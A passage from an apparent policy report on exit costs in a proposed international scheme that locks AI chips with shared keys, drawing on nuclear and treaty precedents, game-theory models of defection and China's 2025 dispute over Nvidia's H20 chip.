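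Britain also needed inspectors, so its own nuclear regulator took over Euratom's domestic work. Britain signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 2018, long before the old arrangements ended. Nobody had to seal a store or shut a reactor on exit day. The handover went smoothly because Britain was on good terms with the agencies involved and already had nuclear weapons, so they did not fear that it was leaving to build them.

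### France and the American warheads in 1966

France left NATO's integrated command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. Some French units in Germany had American nuclear warheads for their weapons. France owned the missiles and aircraft, while American soldiers guarded the warheads and could release them only on an order from Washington. President de Gaulle told President Johnson of his decision in a letter that CVCE's *France and NATO* dates to 7 March. French troops in Germany were to leave NATO command by 1 July, according to EBSCO. The American nuclear support depended on that command link and ended with it. France had never held the keys, and Prospect's *The way we were* reports that in 1958 NATO's commander refused to tell de Gaulle where the American weapons in France were. Allied troops had until April 1967 to leave France, and the alliance could no longer count on the French airfields,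 hospitals and supply lines it had paid for, as Time's *New NATO, New Continent* reported. France and its allies then negotiated new terms, including a December 1966 agreement, documented by CVCE, that let 60,000 French soldiers stay in Germany.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held the keys | Who held the hardware | Who paid | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's Soviet reactor | Nobody; the IAEA could inspect but not switch it off | North Korea | North Korea and the IAEA each covered their own costs | Unresolved since 2003 |
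| Ukraine's strategic warheads | Russia | Ukraine | Russia supplied fuel, with $60 million from the United States | About four and a half years |
| Galileo's back-up security site | The EU | Britain hosted the site | The EU side had to replace it; Britain got no refund | Four years and eight months from vote to opening |
| Euratom material and equipment | Euratom, then Britain's regulator, as inspectors | British companies and public bodies | Britain bought the equipment | Three years and nine months from notice |
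| American warheads for French units | The United States | American guards held the warheads; France held the weapons that carried them | Each side kept its own property | Under four months |

The French case was quickest because the country with the keys also owned the warheads and had its own soldiers guarding them. No proposal for chip keys includes foreign guards in ordinary data centres. Ownership without guards would give less control over the equipment, since a cloud company from a remaining state could own all the chips in a building and still be unable to remove them.

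### What the cases suggest for chips

A slow settlement would cost much more for chips than for warheads, because warheads earn no income. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $3.1 billion new. As an illustration, if their value fell evenly to zero over five years and each could earn $2 an hour, locking them would cost the owners $4.8 million a day in lost income, while the chips kept losing about $1.7 million a day in value. In a dispute as long as Ukraine's, they would lose almost nine-tenths of their original value.

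Whether delay helps the departing state would depend on how reliable the locks are. Ukraine held out for two years and got better terms, because Washington and Moscow both wanted the warheads gone and could not wait. If chips lock reliably, the remaining holders can wait, and the departing state's own companies will press it to settle. If the state might break the locks, delay helps it, though less than it helped Ukraine, because chips that took 18 months to free would already have lost 30 per cent of their value under the same assumption.

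Goldschmidt's argument about timing applies well to chips. The members could attach the rules to each chip through an agreement that the buyer's government signs before delivery and that stays in force until someone exports or destroys the chip. This would give the signers a clear legal basis for refusing licences after an exit, a means of enforcement that the 1977 agreement with North Korea lacked. The agreement should take effect on delivery rather than on withdrawal, so that nobody has to decide first whether the state has left.

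The rules in the 1977 agreement also stayed with the material. A treaty could apply the same principle to AI models trained on governed chips, keeping them under the members' rules after an exit. Enforcing this would be much harder than with plutonium, which is difficult to make and leaves traces that inspectors can measure. A state could secretly copy a model onto an ordinary disk, so the rule would be useful mainly as grounds for sanctions if someone found the model in use.

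Euratom's settlement is the best model for private owners. It left property with the companies using it and priced the shared equipment from existing accounts, which avoided a valuation dispute. A chip treaty would have to fix the valuation method in advance, because companies write off hardware at different speeds and an old book value could be far from the market price. Owners would also have to receive payment, or permission to export their chips, before the chips locked.

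The Galileo precedent applies to the members' own offices. If the departing state hosted a centre that kept the register of chips, stored signing devices or distributed licences, the others would need a replacement before the exit. MIRI's 12-month notice period would be too short if the replacement took as long as Galileo's Spanish site. The members would do better to keep two working copies of each office from the start, in different countries that are not both in the same bloc.

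Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in exchange for reactor fuel and security assurances, and only the fuel proved reliable. A state asked to ship its chips abroad would have good reason to insist on payment at the port and to value a promise of access to other countries' data centres much less, because the signers could withdraw that access at the next renewal.

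## Do exit costs deter defection or encourage it?

A state that left an arrangement for sharing chip keys could lose the use of its chips, its supply of new ones and its reputation as a reliable partner. Those losses might keep members in. But a state that would lose too much by leaving openly can break the rules in secret instead, and one that expects to be trapped may never join. Since no such arrangement exists, the evidence consists of simple models and of what states have done in other agreements.

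### When an agreement holds

Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly defect to get ahead. Once the other side finds out, it drops the limits too and the two race. Either one side ends up dominant or the race ends in a catastrophe for both. The model uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure everything else against it.
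- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race. If it is 1.5, a state values winning half as much again as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect and no catastrophe occurs.

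The first defector can expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). The agreement holds if neither side gains by defecting, so the condition is

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W), the value of winning, at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. With these values, defecting makes sense only if a state thinks its chance of winning after defecting, P(W|D), is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie consider such odds unlikely if the other side detects violations quickly, because it would start racing soon afterwards and the contest would be nearly even.

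Aarne and Petrie support the 10 per cent risk with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race. Their figure for U(W) is much more of a guess. They say it could be from 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they had.

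| U(W) | P(doom) | Agreement holds if P(W\|D) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The last row is worrying because, between evenly matched rivals, even instant detection only lowers the defector's chance of winning to about 0.5. A government that valued winning three times as highly as the agreement would therefore defect even if it expected to be caught at once.

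Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which nobody would defect however large a lead it expected, but they make a slip here. They put the threshold at 1/U(W). The right value comes from setting P(W|D) to 1, which leaves U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, or

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33, not 0.67, so the agreement is safer than they say. The two formulas give the same threshold at U(W) = 2. Above that, their threshold is too low and can make an unsafe agreement look safe. If U(W) were 4, the agreement would be safe under their formula at any risk of catastrophe above 0.25, but a state certain to win a race with a 30 per cent risk could expect 2.8. The correct threshold is 0.75. The error does not affect their figure of 0.74.

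Shared keys can change P(W|D), the chance that a state wins if it defects. Suppose a state is far enough ahead to have an 80 per cent chance of winning. With Aarne and Petrie's other figures, the expected value of defecting is 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is higher than that of staying in the agreement. If its chips would lock and its chance fell to 50 per cent, the expected value would be 0.675. Unlike detection, locks can also push the chance well below one half, because the defector's chips stop while the other members' chips keep running. That could hold an agreement together even in the last row of the table, if the locks work and the defector has few uncontrolled chips.

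As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model favors agreements by treating losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. This change does not overturn their general conclusion, which they expect to hold under more realistic assumptions.

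### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

Defection in this model always begins in secret, but a real member could also give notice and leave. Notice gives the other members months to change the keys and prepare, whereas they can't respond to a secret violation until somebody discovers it.

An exit cost can lead a state to cheat when it would otherwise have left openly. In an invented example, staying in the agreement and obeying it is worth 1 to the state, leaving openly is worth 1.2, and cheating is worth 1.1 on average, allowing for the chance of being caught. The state's best choice is to leave. If the members introduce an exit cost of 0.3 that falls only on states that give notice, leaving is worth 0.9 and the state's best choice is to cheat. Any exit cost above 0.1 makes cheating the best choice.

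Better detection changes the result. Suppose a cheat who escapes detection gets 1.3 and one who is caught gets 0.5. If the others catch one cheat in four, cheating is worth 1.1, as above. Its value falls below 1 once they catch more than 37.5 per cent of cheats, and to 0.8 if they catch 62.5 per cent.

| | Stay and obey | Leave openly | Cheat | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit cost, weak detection | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Leaves |
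| Exit cost, weak detection | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Cheats |
| No exit cost, strong detection | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Leaves |
| Exit cost, strong detection | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Stays |

Only the combination in the last row keeps this state in the agreement and stops it from cheating. Members that cannot detect cheating would do better to make leaving easy, since they would at least see which states left.

It also matters whether a caught cheat loses as much as a state that leaves openly. MIRI's duty to surrender large chip clusters during the notice period applies to a state that announces its withdrawal, so a cheat avoids it until someone proves the violation. Locks can penalise both, because the signers can refuse licences to an expelled state as easily as to one that left. If locks took a further 0.3 from a caught cheat, leaving it with 0.2, the members would need to catch about 27 per cent of cheats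 to deter cheating, down from 37.5 per cent.

To detect cheating, MIRI's draft has the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with full access to what the agreement's technical body collects. It also protects whistleblowers and their families and obliges the parties to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues hope that people working on a secret project might report it because they fear superintelligence themselves. The draft allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country, and if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand that the state give up AI hardware. But an inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each veto inspections of their own sites. The two countries with the most chips would therefore be the hardest to inspect, and the most likely to respond to a high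 exit cost by cheating in secret instead of leaving.

### Whether binding rules are less stable

Aarne and Petrie suspect that an agreement in which chips only report on their work would be more stable than one in which chips enforce a ruleset. Under a reporting agreement, a state that caught its rival cheating could abandon the limits the same day, because it would still have full control of its own chips. The cheating state would therefore gain little from defecting first, and P(W|D) would stay near 0.5.

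Under a binding ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way round its guarantee processors could break the rules while its rivals were still bound. It would build a lead while they worked to release their own chips. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of such a one-sided failure might put major states off signing.

When a reporting agreement collapses, both sides own large numbers of unrestricted chips that they can immediately use for forbidden training, so the race would be faster and riskier. Aarne and Petrie observe that this danger may make defection less attractive, since P(doom) is higher. They would prefer binding rules only if breaking the limits for a short time, perhaps a few hours, could bring a decisive advantage, which they thought implausible in April 2025.

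Their argument holds for secret circumvention but not for open exit. A state that leaves a reporting agreement keeps all its chips ready to use, whereas one that leaves a ruleset agreement has chips that still obey the old rules and may soon lock. Binding rules therefore make open exit less attractive and successful cheating more rewarding, much like the exit cost in the example.

The voting rule affects how much a state could gain by cheating. In a 5-of-9 arrangement, the other eight holders could sign a looser ruleset for their own chips as soon as they had proof of cheating, and the cheat's lead would last only until chip owners installed it. If three approvers must all sign, the cheat could refuse and keep its rivals bound until the others removed its key. Letting the remaining members quickly lift the limits on their own chips would reduce the reward for cheating, but it would need safeguards,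 because a false accusation could end the limits just as fast.

### Barriers to exit as a barrier to entry

An exit cost affects states that have not yet joined as well as members. In another invented example, a state is deciding whether to sign. Staying out is worth 0.93. Membership has an 80 per cent chance of going well, which would be worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance of going badly, for instance because the other members use the rules against the state. If it goes badly, staying in would be worth 0.5 and leaving 0.8.

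If exit is free, joining is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the state signs. With an exit cost of 0.3, leaving after things go badly is worth 0.5, the same as staying, so joining is worth 0.90 and the state does not sign. It would sign with an exit cost of up to 0.15.

Helfer describes a right to withdraw as insurance against an agreement that turns out badly, which can persuade more states to join and to accept deeper commitments. Finke similarly argues that governments will want a plausible way out of an AI agreement, because they will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other subjects. Finke adds that violations are more likely under an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty, and points to Koremenos and Nau for a full discussion of exit as an incentive to take part.

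A state that others can outvote has the most reason to want the right to leave. Exit clauses are more common in international organisations that decide by majority than in those that decide unanimously. In a chip arrangement, a state holding one share of a 5-of-9 key would need a way out more than an approver, which can block any rule it dislikes. But an approver's exit would do more damage, so the members would most want to restrict exit for approvers, even though they need it least.

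MIRI warns that a state leaving a coalition that included the United States and China would be especially well placed to race for superintelligence, because the coalition would contain most of the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal", but they admit that effective barriers are hard to create, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They describe the methods in their own draft as minimal.

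MIRI would encourage states to join by making it less attractive to stay out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition, and those countries could not buy advanced chips. In the example, if these measures cut the value of staying out from 0.93 to 0.88, the state would join despite the exit cost of 0.3.

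A critic questioned online whether states would accept the terms, and one of the draft's authors replied that states would negotiate the withdrawal terms heavily. The author had little confidence in the particular terms because the team has no special expertise in them. The author put more weight on the situation the draft assumes, in which some world leaders fear superintelligence and states outside the coalition would lose access to chips or have their AI projects disrupted by it. Under those conditions, neither refusing to sign nor leaving would look attractive, whatever the withdrawal terms.

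That is reasonable, but it makes the agreement depend on the fear that led to it. If a government's P(doom) fell, it would have more reason to leave just as the exit barrier began to hold it back. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. This seems more durable, because concessions raise the value of the agreement itself. In the earlier case of a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, concessions that raised its value of the agreement from 1 to just above 1.08 would be enough. The leader would then have a reason to stay as well as to sign.

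### What exits from international organisations show

The broadest evidence on why states leave comes from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* They searched a century of news coverage, checked it against archives and other sources, and found 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About four-fifths were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions by the other members. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year, and the rate has not risen.

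By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic, used when a state has failed to change an organisation from within. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won better terms on postal costs and withdrew its notice before the waiting period ended. Members of a key arrangement should therefore expect many more threats than departures, and a threat alone should not trigger a change of keys.

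About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it, which is a strong argument for making exit costs reversible. Destroying a former member's chips would make its return much harder.

According to the same research, states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. This weakens the idea that strict rules by themselves drive members out. It does not prove that locks would be harmless, because states that dislike strict enforcement may never join such organisations, and none of the organisations studied could switch off a member's data centres. The sample covers bodies with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, and most of them have little to do with weapons. The NPT would not qualify because it has no secretariat of its own.

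States face penalties for leaving international organizations. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that after a country leaves, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the exit itself, since states that leave have often already drifted away from the other members. These penalties would be small for a government that expected to win a race to powerful AI. Finke also doubts that reputation would matter much, because its value depends on continuing trade between states with and without advanced AI.

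The evidence on whether one exit leads to others is mixed. Most withdrawals are isolated. But after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017, and departures by powerful states make others more likely to go. Exits that hurt the leaver can deter others, since other governments watch how the leaver fares. A powerful member's exit would threaten a chip arrangement more than most organisations, because it could change who can sign as well as who pays the dues.

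Countries whose power is declining are also more likely to withdraw, because their bargaining position is about to get worse. If the same holds for AI, a state that is falling behind would be more likely to leave than the leader. MIRI worries more about a state that thinks it can win. Both would have reasons to leave, but an exit cost would deter the weaker state more because it would have less to gain outside the arrangement.

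### Why arms control is rare

The most useful study of cheating in arms agreements is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). It examines why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement could give both sides the same balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can ease the fear of cheating, the usual explanation, but also reveal other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

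In their model, one state may build weapons and another watches it. The watched state will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for good behaviour, and G is what the state gains by being armed instead of caught and punished. δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to arm.

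With invented values of 0.95 for δ, 3 for S, 12 for G and 0.1 for k, the watcher must notice at least 29 per cent of attempts if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 71 per cent if each has a 20 per cent chance. For chips, moderate monitoring may be enough against slow physical tampering, but a firmware flaw would require very close monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman also consider open defection, in which the watched state shuts out the inspectors and then arms. The other states respond at once, but they can no longer use the inspectors' access to plan an attack. A state has a reason to defect openly only if it fears what the others might do while it is still exposed. A lock on its chips would add to that fear, because the keys that let the other members penalize a state for leaving would also let them hurt a state that had not left.

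Coe and Vaynman examine three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Remaining doubts about its weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

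These three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure covers all military spending in the contests, not just the arming caused by fear of inspection. Coe and Vaynman give a less precise estimate of that fear's effect, attributing a substantial portion of the failures to it. The cases show that a state can block inspections without breaking the rules. In a chip arrangement, members that treated every obstruction as proof of cheating would sometimes lock the chips of a state that had complied.

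Guarantee processors might ease this problem. Aarne and Petrie stress that a chip's user would always know which claim the chip was proving and could refuse to prove it, so a data centre could show that it had obeyed a training limit without letting inspectors in. This protects the data centre's information but does not limit the power to stop the chips, which is the larger worry for a government that depends on them.

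### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

China has already reacted to the suspicion that a foreign power could control its chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry location tracking. It also claimed that American AI experts had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It does not seem to have published evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

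Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should never have kill-switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. His objection applies most directly to a control that one company or government holds. An arrangement in which China held a share of the key and could inspect the design would be different, but the chips would still contain a way to stop them.

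Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to halt production, according to press reports in August 2025. Reports in September said the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but their orders have stayed low.

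Security fears were probably not Beijing's only reason for steering buyers away from the H20. It also wanted to build up its own chipmakers, and a complaint about backdoors gave it a respectable reason to send buyers to them. The episode therefore cannot show how much a lock would reduce demand, but it does show that a government with a domestic alternative may give up better foreign chips before anyone has proved that a lock exists. China had not agreed to any shared control of the H20, so its behaviour is better evidence of whether states would join an arrangement than of how members would treat one another.

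### Which costs keep states in

An exit cost is most likely to deter defection if it takes effect gradually, applies to states that cheat as well as those that leave openly, and ends when the state returns. Operating licences that lapse a few months after an exit come closest to meeting these conditions. The delay gives a government time to move essential services, and the other signers can refuse licences to a state caught cheating or resume them for one that returns. The deterrent effect still depends on inspections, because a state whose cheating goes undetected keeps receiving licences.

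The duty to surrender or destroy chips before leaving is much more likely to backfire. A state that gave notice would lose the chips it had declared, so a government that thought it might leave one day would have a reason to under-report its chips from the start. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 5,000 hidden H100s could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. If those chips were not on the register, the other members would not notice they were missing. Requiring the state to ship its chips abroad instead of destroying them would not remove the incentive to hide some first.

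Exit costs that rise over time can lead a state to leave early. Suppose the state from the joining example, for which being outside is worth 0.93 today, faces the same 20 per cent risk that membership goes badly. Leaving costs it only 0.02 now, because most of its chips have no locks, but will cost 0.3 once governed chips have replaced them. Leaving now is worth 0.91 and waiting has an expected value of 0.90, so the state leaves now, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If the cost stayed at 0.02, waiting would be worth 0.956 and the state would stay.

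Rising exit costs would be a problem for any arrangement that began with today's chips, because each governed chip that replaced an old one would make leaving harder. Members could reduce the problem by promising early on that a state leaving in good standing would keep a baseline ruleset. The promise would have to be built into the chips as well as written into the treaty, because a departing state would have little reason to trust signatures that others could withhold.

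A state with its own chip industry can eventually avoid most of these costs, so a harsh exit rule gives it one more reason to invest in factories. A secure supply of chips would give members a better reason to stay than a heavier penalty for leaving. Members could offer long-term contracts for governed chips at ordinary prices, and a share of the manufacturing. A government that built its own chips would then be paying for independence it hoped not to need. China's treatment of the H20 suggests that even this offer might not satisfy a major power, but it would probably be enough for a smaller state with no prospect of making advanced chips.
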